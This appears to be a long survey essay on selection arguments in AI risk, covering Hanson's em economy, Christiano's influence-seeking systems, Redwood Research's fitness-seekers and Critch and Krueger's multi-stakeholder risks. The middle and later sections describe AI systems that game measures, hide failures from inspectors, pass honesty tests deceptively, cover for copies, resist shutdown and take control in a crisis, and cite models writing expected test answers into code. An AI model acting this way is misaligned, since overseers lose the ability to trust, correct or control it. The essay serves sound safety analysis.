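Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, brought both parts together in a book-length description of a society of ems. He estimated that by the time engineers have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will have fallen to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He called all the copies of one person a "clan" and expected most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. He has also given smaller figures, "the first few dozen uploads" in 1994 and the few hundred most productive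 humans on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show. These are guesses, but even the largest is only one person in eight million of the present population.

This concentration occurs because talent no longer costs extra. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes Hanson's comparison of lawyers and janitors in a piece marking the book's release on Econlib, an economics site. Employers today hire fewer lawyers partly because lawyers are expensive. If an excellent lawyer costs no more to copy than anyone else, employers have no reason to choose a mediocre one, and the difference in pay largely disappears.

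Hanson's estimate of growth was higher than in 1998. In the book's *Introduction* and first chapters (Hanson, 2016), he suggested that the em economy might double about once a month. He based this partly on history, which *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) had divided into hunting, farming and industry. The forager population doubled roughly every 250,000 years, the farming population every 1,000 years, and industrial output every 15 years. Growth thus sped up about 250-fold and then about 67-fold, and another speed-up of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between three weeks and three months. He also based the estimate on how long present factories take to produce their own mass in machines. Hanson admitted that the historical pattern rests on a few data points and is poorly understood.

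He expected this era to last only a year or two before something stranger replaced it. But the typical em would run about 1,000 times faster than a human and experience most of a century in a month, so the ems' customs would have plenty of time to change.

Many ems would be copies made for a single task, as in Bostrom's account. Scott Alexander describes one use of such copies in *Book Review* (2016), on his blog Slate Star Codex. A company lets one em take a vacation every day. Each morning the company makes 1,000 copies of the rested em, works them for 24 hours, and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant vacation, yet 99.9% of the workforce is working at any moment.

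### Two lineages that differ by 2%

Low margins make small differences in ability important. Suppose that workers from two lineages each cost $98 a day to run. One from the ordinary lineage brings in $100 a day, and one from the better lineage $102. The profits are $2 and $4, so if both lineages spend all their profit on new copies, the better one grows at twice the rate. Let the ordinary lineage double every month. The better one then quadruples, the ratio between them doubles, and a lineage that starts with 1% of the workers reaches half after

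log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 months.

If the workers cost almost nothing to run, the same 2% would matter much less. Profits would be close to $100 and $102, and the ratio would grow by only about 1.4% a month. The better lineage would then need more than 27 years, far longer than Hanson's em era. So the fall in wages speeds up selection among lineages.

The better lineage becomes dominant sooner if employers can tell the lineages apart. Suppose they dismiss nobody but give every new job to the better lineage. If the number of jobs doubles each month, that lineage holds half of them in just under a month. After ten months, the ordinary workers still have all their original jobs, but these make up about 0.1% of the total.

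Hanson still expected many lineages rather than one that takes everything, because jobs call for different abilities and because a large family of copies thinks alike, which he saw in 1994 as a handicap in creative work. The example also assumes that the 2% advantage lasts. If the ordinary workers can learn what the better ones do differently, the method spreads without the lineage growing.

### Who would keep the profit?

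Readers of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, disputed whether ems would keep any profit. Hanson had calculated that the best workers could take about an extra hour of leisure a day. One commenter replied that any em earning more than the cost of its hardware would face a rival, perhaps its own copy, willing to work for a cent less. The commenter predicted that a few trillion exceptional people would then work at full capacity just to stay alive for another minute.

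Hanson answered that clans would prevent this by contract. A clan pays to train and market its members, and a new copy may take a job only if it pays the clan a fraction of its wages. Clans without such contracts could not recover these costs and would go bankrupt. This adds a selection argument about organisations to the one about workers. The commenter was not convinced, because a copy facing deletion has nothing to lose by accepting a wage its contract forbids. If one escapes and sells its labour cheaply, its copies can take over the clan's market. The outcome depends on whether clans can keep control of their members' copies. In Hanson's book, the theft of minds is one of the ems' greatest fears, so he did not regard that control as certain.

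### The debate with Yudkowsky

All this assumes that many competitors survive long enough for selection to work. Hanson defended that assumption against Yudkowsky in late 2008, in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias, where both then wrote. Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion inside a single project. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to the brains of apes gave one species control of the planet. He thought an AI might find similarly important improvements and would then need nobody else's help.

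Hanson replied that the ability to get things done consists mostly of many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, more than any single project could produce. The leading project would have to buy most of what it used and would profit by selling what it discovered, so its advances would reach others. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he expected machine intelligence to bring a greater discontinuity than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. But those revolutions had spread through trade and imitation, and he expected the next one to do so too.

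The disagreement depends partly on how quickly discoveries spread compared with how quickly the leader advances. A project with a three-month lead is about 9% more capable than its rival if abilities double every two years, but eight times as capable if they double every month. Hanson's own forecast of very fast growth therefore makes any given delay in copying more dangerous, and copying must speed up along with invention for the world to stay multipolar.

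His view has some historical support. In the opening chapters of his book, Hanson argued that the gains from farming were shared more widely than those from the arrival of humans, and the gains from industry more widely still, because latecomers had become better at copying pioneers. He also admitted that ems would break this trend, since the descendants of a tiny fraction of humanity would dominate the new society, though he did not expect power to be concentrated. In 2016 he still thought AI "quite unlikely to explode in one small place" and take over the world.

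### Why Hanson did not write a warning

Bostrom treated the loss of present values as a catastrophe to avert, while Hanson thought similar losses had happened many times. He opens his book by observing that modern readers would shudder at their ancestors' views on slavery, sex, war and religion, and that the ancestors would find the readers just as strange. He attributed less of the difference to moral progress than most people do, and more to adaptation. Farming, for example, required obedience, hard work and stricter religion, and people drifted back towards the habits of foragers as industry made them richer. Hanson expected ems to be poor, and therefore to return to something like farmers' values.

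Hanson called the present exception a "dreamtime". Rich people have few children and spend heavily on art, medicine and other things, partly to impress one another. He considered this behaviour biologically maladaptive and did not expect it to last.

Hanson argued that individual choices are not enough for humanity to choose its future deliberately, because evolution "needs only variation and differential selection". (He leaves out inheritance, which is almost perfect when the offspring is an exact copy.) To stop evolution, a world authority would have to control nearly all reproduction, by force where necessary. Partial limits might achieve nothing, since they favour whoever is best at evading them. If a government allocates the right to reproduce according to political power, it favours those who are good at getting political power. The same objection applies to the permits and quotas that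 Shulman and Bostrom later proposed for digital minds.

So Hanson agreed with Bostrom's 2004 view that only something like a singleton could halt the process, but they drew different conclusions. Hanson thought coordination on that scale was hard, risky and far beyond present abilities. As early as 2000, in a mailing-list message titled *Re: Moravec article available* (Hanson 2000), he had praised a passage in which the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that in the long run "survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing".

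In 1994 Hanson therefore advised readers to invest in assets other than their own labour, and urged governments to tax uploads rather than ban them, if they had to act. He argued that delay would make matters worse because computers would get cheaper in the meantime. The first uploads would then multiply faster when they came, and latecomers would have less chance to join them. He also warned against keeping uploads in a separate, heavily taxed class, because segregated groups are more likely to rebel.

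The fact that values have always changed makes further change likely, but it doesn't show that the next change will be harmless. Hanson himself wrote that adaptive behaviour can be bad for the world as a whole. He expected most ems to be glad to exist, but this is weak evidence that the change would be harmless, because employers would have picked them partly for that gladness.

### Caplan and the most obedient workers

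Some of the sharpest criticism came from Caplan, a friend of Hanson's. Hanson had tried to reassure readers by pointing out that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few centuries ago, had lived near subsistence. In a second post at Econlib (2016), Caplan asked whether hearing this would make parents feel better about a child's poverty, and thought it would make them feel worse.

Caplan also asked why employers would not copy the most robot-like humans they could find. Hanson's ems fall in love, swear and form loyal teams. Employers choosing among billions of people might prefer someone with little interest in any of this, and Caplan thought most of the book's details would then be roughly the opposite of what would happen. He was accepting Hanson's mechanism and applying it more strictly. Hanson could reply that sociable people are more profitable because they work better in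 teams, but nobody can test this on ems.

Hanson and Caplan disagreed less about the facts than about whether to count ems as our descendants. In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan reports a conversation in which they reached almost complete agreement. Hanson's summary was that most creatures recognisably descended from us will live near subsistence, though the few who are not robots may stay rich. Caplan's was that humans will continue to live well, and that a much larger number of machines will earn only enough to subsist. The same forecast therefore describes mass poverty among our descendants if ems are included, but a comfortable retirement for humanity if ems are considered machines.

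### Alexander and the ascended economy

Alexander liked the book but doubted Hanson's frequent assumption that competition will lead people to adopt the most efficient institutions, including prediction markets, which Hanson had spent decades promoting. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander compares this assumption with a 1900 forecast by the engineer John Watkins, who expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Competition removes an inefficient custom only if the inefficiency is large enough to matter and someone offers a workable alternative.

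The review also mentioned the "ascended economy" that Critch later credited, an idea Alexander developed in a separate essay, *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016). Hanson's ems still have wants of their own, but Alexander asked what would happen if firms kept trading after nobody with human wants was left in them.

His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first its inventor, staff and chief executive all have purposes besides profit. In the essay on Slate Star Codex, the company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the staff with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each replacement is good for profits but removes someone who wanted more than profit. The company's remaining links with people are its customers and shareholders.

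Those links could also weaken if other companies replaced both. Suppose a mine sells ore to a robot factory and uses the money to buy robots. If the robots dig 10% more ore each year, the two firms together grow about 117-fold in fifty years without selling anything to a person. Nothing in economics rules this out, since a buyer needs money but doesn't have to enjoy the goods.

It is less clear how such firms would escape their owners. While people hold the shares, they can demand dividends or close the mine. Automating the battery company requires only a desire for profit, not selection. A complete break from humans would require something more, such as courts no longer enforcing shareholders' rights, or firms outgrowing their rivals by paying nothing to people. This kind of selection may be slow if dividends are a small part of profits. Alexander called the essay speculative, but it changed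 the subject from competing minds to competing companies.

### What survives after language models

Hanson's order of events has been wrong so far. He assumed that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level abilities. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, are already doing much office work, but nobody has emulated a human brain. The world he describes in his chapters on how ems sleep, marry and retire may never exist.

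This does not affect the 1998 growth model, which never depended on where the machine intelligence came from. The economics of copying also carries over. A company trains a model once, at great expense, and then runs as many copies as customers will pay for. Few companies can afford the training, so a small number of model families do most of the work, much as Hanson expected of his clans. Several firms sell rival models and quickly adopt one another's methods, which fits Hanson's side of the 2008 debate better than Yudkowsky's. That evidence is limited, because Yudkowsky was talking about systems that can redesign themselves.

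Hanson's argument about values applies less well to language models. Uploads multiplied according to the wages they would accept, and they varied because the people scanned varied. Copies were almost identical to their parents, so selection accounted for nearly all change in the population's values. Language models don't require wages, and developers can alter their behaviour between versions, so an obedient workforce no longer depends on finding obedient people to scan. Selection now acts more on developers' choices, through which models sell.

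Hanson's reassurance is also harder to accept when applied to language models. An em is a person's mind on different hardware, so it is natural to call its successors descendants. Language models learned from human writing but do not emulate a human brain. Hanson still regards AIs as offspring of a kind, and has argued since 2023 that much of the fear of them is the old fear that later generations will not share our values.

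Over the same years, Hanson's own worry has shifted to culture. He argues that the world's many small cultures have merged into a few large ones, while peace and wealth allow bad customs to last. Norms still change quickly, but they drift because there is less variety and weaker selection to correct them. He considers falling birth rates the main symptom. The idea grows out of his 2016 discussion of the "dreamtime", where he wrote that the industrial world changes faster than cultural selection can adapt. Hanson thus sees too little selection among human societies, whereas Hendrycks fears too much among AIs, and both could be right because the competitors are different.

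## Is Christiano's story of influence-seeking systems a selection argument?

Christiano's story is partly a selection argument. Hanson's ems compete in an economy after somebody has made them. Paul Christiano (2019) argued in *What failure looks like* that something similar could happen earlier, while developers are still training an AI system, and leave them with software that seeks power although nobody asked for it. He presented this as more realistic than a sudden takeover by a single AI. In his story, AI improves over several years and runs more and more of society, but developers have not solved intent alignment.

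In Part I of the post, institutions get better at whatever they can measure, and human judgement gradually has less influence over events. This story depends little on selection. In Part II, some systems act to expand their own influence and eventually take control. Selection helps explain where these systems come from and why they are hard to remove, but not why they finally revolt.

### A police force with fewer complaints

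Law enforcement is one of Christiano's examples. Suppose a city lets software run its police and scores the software by how many complaints residents make each month. The software tries many small changes and keeps those that lower the number. Some send patrols to streets with many burglaries. Others make the complaint form longer or put pressure on people who complain often. Complaints fall from 1,000 a month to 600. Better policing accounts for 300 of the drop and discouraging residents from complaining accounts for the other 100, but the city sees only the total.

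Christiano expected machine learning to make such problems worse. Anyone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can test a thousand messages and see which work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. Tobias Baumann asked in a comment why AI should change much, given that human organisations also chase what is easy to measure. Christiano replied that machine learning largely consists of methods that try many things and do more of what works.

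For a while the city can correct the software. The city shortens the form and adds a survey of how safe people feel, and the software learns to raise the survey results, partly by hiding its failures. As the software's methods grow more complicated, human inspectors can no longer follow them. The city then needs AI for inspection too, and must again choose a measurable way to score it. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and experts would disagree about whether the trend was bad.

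Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, suggested five reasons why people might not stop using the software in time. Anyone who gave it up would do worse by short-term measures than those who kept it. Its beneficiaries would lobby against restrictions, and many people would honestly doubt that it did harm. Society might no longer function without it, and the AI systems might themselves resist a change. A police chief who switched the software off would face 400 more complaints a month and could lose her job over them. Clarke compared this to the position of Māori chiefs in New Zealand, each of whom needed guns to keep up with the others. Trade with the British made the Māori better off at first, but over time they lost much of their control over their future.

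Competition between organisations helps explain why the chief keeps the software, but it acts mostly as an incentive, since she can see what would happen to her without it. Even under a world government with a single police force, trial and error would lead to the longer form. Christiano later wrote that he considered power-seeking by misaligned systems the main way the problem becomes permanent, so the worst outcome of Part I depends on Part II.

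### Software that keeps itself in charge

Christiano's examples of influence-seeking patterns are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such a pattern appears in a large system, it tends to gain power and can dominate the system unless competitors or deliberate suppression hold it back. He feared that training would produce AI systems of this kind.

The police software could have a policy that tries to keep the streets safe, or one that tries to keep control of the police and gain more officers, money and data. The power-seeking policy would also work hard to reduce complaints, because the developers would otherwise replace it. Nobody can therefore tell from a good score which policy the developers have.

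Suppose the city then tests its software for honesty and gives more responsibility to whatever passes. Seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence, so a clever influence-seeker passes too. *What failure looks like* calls such attempts at suppression "immune systems", and they work only while the suppressor knows more than the thing it suppresses. When the software can outthink human inspectors, the city needs AI inspectors, but their training may have made them influence-seekers as well.

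For years, most of the influence-seeking systems' behavior looks like good service. Occasionally a system fails badly. A police program, for example, might start seizing resources and try to stop the city from shutting it down. People repair the damage each time, and if they catch every small failure early, they may never get a larger warning. Eventually society depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they all failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures. The influence-seekers, which had gained most by behaving well, now gain more by securing whatever they will control after the crisis. The police software stops obeying the mayor, and the officials who might restore order rely on other software that has also stopped obeying. Christiano also described a version without open destruction, in which military leaders one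 day give an order and nothing happens.

Some readers misunderstood what Christiano meant by "influence". An article in Vox took it to mean social persuasion, and Carl Shulman objected in a comment under Christiano's post. He wrote that systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, so selection favours them if people produce them, even by accident, and fail to weed them out. He said living things are adapted to survive and expand for the same reason. Christiano agreed that Vox had made a mistake, said his choice of word had probably caused it, and gave control of the military as a central example of what he meant. Shulman also complained that the post's mild language hid the likely outcome, in which robot armies seize the world from humanity. Christiano accepted that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II, but he thought people would already have lost by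 the time the armies appeared.

### Lewontin's conditions inside a training run

Shulman's version is clearly a selection argument. Whether training fits it depends on Lewontin's conditions, and training easily meets two of them, variation and inheritance. Policies vary because training starts from random numbers and tries out actions partly at random. Each version of a policy inherits nearly all of the previous version's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

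Whether the policies propagate at different rates is less certain. Christiano wrote that influence-seeking policies would "also score well", which means about as well as honest ones, not better. If the scores are equal, the selection differential is zero, and training does not tend to replace honest policies with influence-seeking ones.

Christiano worried partly because influence-seekers might be more common than policies that pursue the developers' intended aim. Influence is useful for many aims, and the developers intended only one, so a search that accepts any policy with a good score might find an influence-seeker more often. This is an argument about variation, because the mix among the competent policies left after training depends on how easily the search finds each kind.

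The faulty measures of Part I can also make an influence-seeking policy score better than an honest one. In the police example, an honest policy reduces complaints to 700 a month, while an influence-seeking policy that also discourages 100 residents from complaining reduces them to 600. If inspectors found every discouraged complaint and added it back, both policies would score 700. Better measurement therefore reduces selection for influence-seekers, but training still would not select against them.

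In 2023 a reader, Erich Grunewald, asked whether the argument was circular, since it seemed to claim that training rewards influence-seeking because being rewarded brings influence. Christiano answered with the example of a policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. The policy can reason that a low loss (a low error in training) will help it get paperclips, and so achieve one. Gradient descent, which trains a model by adjusting its parameters in small steps, could then select the policy because of its low loss.

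Christiano's story differs from the older argument that an AI would seek influence because power would help it achieve a goal people had given it. John Maxwell raised the older argument in the comments and mentioned an AI that played a boat-racing game and collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. He argued that if it had been seeking influence, it would have finished the race to fool its supervisors. Christiano replied that he was mostly worried about influence-seeking that emerges "by virtue of selection within that process" and through randomness at the lowest level, whatever goal the developers specify.

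### The same pattern across an economy

Christiano wrote that the concern about influence-seeking systems exists whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or in "a whole economy of interacting agents", and whether the trial and error is gradient descent or engineers tweaking an automated company. These cases share a structure, but they differ in ways that affect how strong the argument is.

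Training usually revises one policy step by step, whereas police software spreads through an economy as more cities buy it and rival suppliers imitate it, so many versions exist at once. Gradient descent can also produce a habit of reasoning that nobody designed or noticed, but in an economy most new versions come from engineers and managers who know what they are trying to change, although they may not foresee how their changes will combine.

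The developer of a model also chooses how it is scored and can stop the run, delete the model and start again, but no one has that power over an economy. Mayors choose software by its price and its record on complaints, voters choose mayors, and neither group is trying to decide what kind of AI will be common in thirty years. Influence-seekers are therefore harder to suppress once they are in use, and Christiano thought a messy, distributed world would give them more and more chances to expand.

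Influence also helps more directly in an economy than in training. A desire for influence helps a policy in training only if it leads to a better score. But a program that already polices ten cities can use its money, data and political allies to win an eleventh contract. The condition that was doubtful in training is therefore easier to meet outside it. However, selection outside training may be much slower, since a city might keep a contract for years, while a training run can make many thousands of adjustments in a few weeks.

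Christiano's argument about training, unlike his economic version, does not need many competitors, so it differs from Bostrom's chapter on multipolar outcomes and Hanson's economy of ems. Christiano wrote that if AI progress were fast enough, the basic problems would be the same but would occur within a laboratory instead of across the world.

### Christiano's reason for hope

Christiano found it somewhat reassuring that training modifies successful policies gradually, because a policy might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. For example, a simple police program that has learned to send patrols to burglaries cannot scheme about its budget. If every later version is a small improvement on that program, the scheming might never begin.

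He answered that training eventually produces policies that are clever enough. Suppose that such a policy still has a slightly wrong idea of what the city wants, perhaps because it treats minor vandalism as unimportant. Its score could improve if it understood the goal better, but it could improve just as much if the policy cared a little more about its own position and therefore worked harder at whatever the developers measure. Training does not favor the better understanding. The hope depends on the policy learning the goal almost perfectly before it becomes sophisticated.

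Christiano was unsure how often influence-seeking would appear. He thought it very plausible that it would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it. But in the comments he said that in his median outcome, people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested another reason for cautious optimism. Influence-seeking may take more computation than simply doing the job, so developers could suppress it to some extent by penalising computation. In Lewontin's terms, this would give the honest policy a higher rate of propagation. Kulveit didn't know whether the method would keep working for much more capable systems. The penalty would also have to outweigh whatever the influence-seeker gained by exploiting faulty measures.

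### Would the systems revolt together?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted the last step of Part II. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they might police one another. He pointed out that the world probably couldn't recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. The researcher Wei Dai replied that such failures can happen without much coordination, as when many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the same period. He thought most leaders today refrain from coups because they would gain little, whereas influence-seeking systems might gain a lot, especially if they expected people to take their influence back.

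Ngo thought the key question was whether enough systems could coordinate against the rest. He expected this to be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. When he reread the post in 2020, he found its account of the catastrophe too vague about what the systems would do, and became less confident in the scenario. Another reader, niplav, argued that each system has a reason to move before the others, but that an early attempt would warn people while they could still respond.

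The dispute is about strategy rather than selection. If influence-seeking software grew at the same rate as honest software, it would still have the same reason to seize control in a crisis. Selection affects how much of the software is influence-seeking when the crisis comes.

### Where the ideas came from

Christiano said in the post that none of its concerns was new. In a later review, niplav complained that it wasn't clear whether Christiano was summarising published texts or ideas already familiar to the people around him.

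Christiano calls Part II an instance of "optimization daemons", an existing name for goal-seeking processes that arise inside a search for something else. Among readers, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo matched Part II step by step with Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over, and Zack Davis called Part I a dark mirror of Christiano's 2013 essay "Why Might the Future Be Good?". These comments support Christiano's remark and show that Part II owes a good deal to the literature on takeover by a single AI. Christiano extended the treacherous turn to many systems and explained how ordinary training might produce such systems.

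### Fitness-seekers

The argument about training has since become more exact. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, summarises the behavioral selection model. In this model, a motivation produces actions in training, those actions earn reward, and the reward affects how much influence the motivation will have on the AI's behaviour in deployment, when the AI does useful work. A motivation is fit if its actions lead to such influence.

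Three families of motivation could be about as fit as possible. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment, or something just before it in the causal chain, such as reward. Schemers, including Christiano's paperclip policy, want something that influence would later bring them. The third family combines other motives that together produce the same behaviour. For instance, a police program that dislikes angry callers and unfinished paperwork might end up with few complaints without caring about its score.

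Since all of these behave almost equally well in training, fitness doesn't determine which one developers get. Redwood Research says this depends on other properties, which it calls "implicit priors". One is simplicity, which matters because a single goal that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more situations. Another consideration favours fitness-seekers over schemers. A schemer has to remember that it seeks reward only for the sake of a distant goal, and reasoning that never improves the score may gradually disappear. This resembles Kulveit's point about cost. Christiano had left open how often each kind would appear, and the model shows why selection alone can't answer that question.

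The model also requires a decision about whose success counts. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, the basic method reinforces each action according to its return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A system might care about reward for the whole task or only about the return on its present action. Redwood Research thinks the second kind may be safer, because a single action is unlikely to be able to take over the world and the separate actions might not be coordinated. A "deployment influence-seeker" wants to be deployed and will give up reward to stay deployed. Redwood Research's term is narrower than Christiano's, which covers any pattern that expands its influence, for any purpose.

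Because of this difference, a test could detect reward-seekers but miss influence-seekers. Developers could honestly offer an AI control of its own training inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker that believed them would take the offer, but an influence-seeker would refuse because it would know that accepting would stop the developers from deploying it.

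Retraining the systems that fail such a test can increase the number of hidden cheats, while discarding those systems would not. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that of 1,000 candidate systems, 800 are honest, 150 cheat openly, and 50 cheat only when nobody can catch them. A test catches 135 of the open cheats and none of the careful ones. If the developers discard those 135, the share of cheats falls from 20% to 7.5%, and 50 of the 65 cheats left are careful ones. If they instead retrain the 135 until all of them pass, and a third pass only because they have learned to hide their cheating, the number of careful cheats rises from 50 to 95.

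Competition between companies makes retraining more tempting. A company that keeps finding misalignment can deploy a system it knows is flawed, train against the warning signs, or fall behind its rivals. Selection among companies can therefore change what selection in training produces, even if no AI system has yet spread through the economy.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* presents automated inspectors as more promising than Christiano does. A reward-seeking inspector watching a copy of itself has no obvious reason to cover for the copy, since it cares only about its own reward. An influence-seeking inspector might, because a scandal could lead the developers to withdraw both. Automated inspection also becomes less effective once the systems can produce attacks that careful human inspection would miss.

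The same 2026 essay cites current models that write the expected answers to tests directly into their code, train on test data, and play down problems in their work. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt found much of this in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, probably because he was giving them very difficult tasks. The essay calls the misalignment "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like fitness-seeking. This evidence supports Part I better than Part II, since it shows systems improving a measure at the expense of the work, and none of the examples shows a system giving up reward to stay in use. A model can also write in the expected answer out of habit, which *Fitness-Seekers* itself classes as something other than fitness-seeking.

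Selection could also continue after training. Redwood Research worries that one running copy of an AI might acquire an ambitious long-term goal by chance and pass it to others through shared memory or code. Such a goal gives the copy a reason to recruit others, while a wish for reward on the present task does not. Lewontin's conditions would then hold even among copies with identical parameters, because the variation and inheritance would be in their memory or code. If a company ran 10,000 copies, each with a one in 10,000 chance of acquiring such a goal, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one did. If the number of copies with the goal then doubled every day, all 10,000 would have it within two weeks.

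Redwood Research describes its analysis as speculative. As an example of a trait that spread this way, it mentions the period when xAI's Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. This shows that an accidental trait can spread among copies through text, but using a name is not a long-term goal, and the trait spread without the copies having to recruit anyone.

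## What did Critch and Krueger mean by failures with many stakeholders?

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, meant catastrophes that result from the combined actions of many people and many AI systems. Such a catastrophe could happen even if each system did what its owner wanted, whereas Christiano's story ends with systems that seek influence for themselves. Critch and Krueger proposed 29 directions for technical research and considered how each might help prevent human extinction, without claiming that extinction was likely. They focused on extinction partly because people can more easily agree on what it is than on what would make a future good. In 2021 Critch added several stories of how many people and AI systems might together cause a catastrophe.

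### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger called an AI technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through farming and industry, and people could not stop or reverse the change even if they all wanted to. They preferred this term to "superintelligent" because a technology could be unstoppable without being smarter than people at everything. A virus can kill an animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and machines that copied themselves quickly enough might overwhelm people in the same way.

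Their definition of an AI system includes any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. An economy of machines can therefore be prepotent even if people could easily switch off any single machine in it. A technology can also become prepotent after its release. For example, if a war between people left them much weaker, they might no longer be able to control machines they could have stopped before.

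Critch and Krueger expected prepotent AI to be deadly unless people worked hard to make it safe. Humans need suitable air, water, food and temperatures, while engineers can build machines that work on Mars or under the ocean. A technology that transformed the whole planet could easily spoil something humans need. Suppose, for illustration, that human life depends on twenty conditions, and that a careless transformation has an independent 90% chance of leaving each one intact. The probability that all twenty survive is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

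Critch and Krueger called prepotent AI "misaligned" only if humanity could not survive it. By that standard, a machine economy that left people alive but powerless would not count as misaligned.

### From one owner and one system to many of each

Critch and Krueger described people as delegating tasks to AI. They distinguished four cases by the number of people and the number of systems, with the number of people first in each label. Self-driving cars can illustrate all four. One owner with one car is single/single delegation. A taxi company with a fleet is single/multi, because an institution counts as one stakeholder if it acts like a single person. Several towns jointly running one traffic-control system is multi/single. An ordinary street is multi/multi, because the cars come from different manufacturers and carry passengers who want different things.

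Each car on that street may serve its passenger perfectly and still help cause a traffic jam. Critch and Krueger mentioned such jams as something manufacturers would have to prevent. They also avoided "alignment" as a general term, because its meaning is unclear when the stakeholders disagree. With several systems, it is also unclear whether the aim is to align each one or the group as a whole.

Most technical research on catastrophic risk from AI had dealt with the single/single case. Critch and Krueger thought success in that case would soon lead to a multi/multi world. Outsiders would want a share of control over any powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories would have strong reasons to build their own systems.

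A method that works for one owner and one system may not be enough in that world. If ten companies each own one obedient system, the method has secured the ten relationships between owner and system, but nobody may have tested how the 45 pairs of systems affect each other. The paper's historical example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing traders' algorithms produced one of the most dramatic events in financial market history.

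Even switching the machines off is harder when there are many of them. A hospital can manage without one sick doctor, but it cannot safely send all its doctors home on the same day. Shutting down only some of the machines can be just as dangerous. For example, a normally safe takeoff becomes dangerous if every air traffic controller is on strike.

Critch and Krueger also asked readers to imagine that, ten years from now, half of humanity could think a thousand times faster. Nobody's aims would have become worse. Science and diplomacy might advance quickly, but pollution might also grow quickly, and some people might try to seize power before others could adapt. They thought powerful, obedient AI could have a similar effect. Progress on single/single delegation might even increase the danger, because companies would release systems as soon as they worked for individual customers.

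Critch and Krueger also gave some evidence that people can coordinate. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. A community of engineers with no formal hierarchy has managed the basic protocols of the internet. Critch and Krueger did not claim to know whether people would coordinate as well over AI, and argued only that it would be wise to prepare technical solutions in advance. The ozone example supports optimism only if people have a similar amount of time to respond to AI.

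### Nine types of risk

Critch and Krueger sorted the routes to extinction into nine types. Five concern the release of AI that humanity cannot survive. In type 1a, no single team is responsible for the dangerous technology. In type 1b, the developers do not realise their technology is prepotent, and in type 1c they do not realise it is misaligned. Type 1d covers release against the developers' wishes, for instance by accident or theft. Type 1e covers deliberate release out of indifference, malice or confusion.

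The other four types are social conditions that make such a release more likely: unsafe development races (2a), economic displacement of humans (2b), human enfeeblement (2c), and poor public discussion of the risks (2d), perhaps because the subject has become partisan or reminds people of science fiction.

Type 1a can happen without any rivalry. For example, one group might run an AI system that manages machine-learning projects online, and another group might publish a new algorithm. If the system finds the algorithm and gains the one ability it lacked to become prepotent, both groups have contributed to the result. Critch and Krueger compared this to carbon emissions, where each country follows its own economic interest and the danger comes from their combined emissions.

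Type 1b includes a brief selection argument. If developers hold back every system that shows a dangerous ability and release the rest, systems that hide their abilities are more likely to be released. The argument is close to Christiano's point about tests for honesty, and it concerns selection during development rather than in the market.

Competition is most obvious in the races of type 2a. Suppose that safety tests take six months and that the leading team is three months ahead of its rival. The leader still finishes three months ahead if both teams run the tests, but finishes three months behind if it alone runs them. Each team might prefer that both test their systems, but neither wants to be the only one testing. Critch and Krueger suggested that rivals would have less reason to race if they could share control of one system. They also imagined a trusted service that would help two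 teams agree on which was likely to win, so that they could merge and give the probable winner slightly more influence.

A single race of this kind can happen without selection. Selection would matter if there were many rounds and the careless teams that survived grew larger and carried their habits into the next round.

### Economic displacement and enfeeblement

Type 2b starts with machines taking over people's jobs. Critch and Krueger considered a world without work bleak, but they saw a threat to human survival only once autonomous corporations had outcompeted human institutions and could supply one another with everything they needed, as in Alexander's "ascended economy". People would then lose the influence they have as workers and customers.

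The loss could be hard to notice while people were getting richer. Suppose people buy 90% of what the machine-run companies sell, and the companies buy the other 10% from one another. If people's purchases grow by 3% a year and trade among the companies grows by 20%, then after about 29 years people account for only 10% of sales, even though they buy more than twice as much as before. A boycott that would once have ruined the companies would then reduce their sales by a tenth.

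At that stage the machine economy might be prepotent, and its waste or resource use could make the Earth uninhabitable. The corporations could prevent this by agreeing to provide something like welfare and environmental protection, but they would need a reason to do so other than people's economic value. No human team would have been responsible for the whole economy, so type 2b leads to type 1a.

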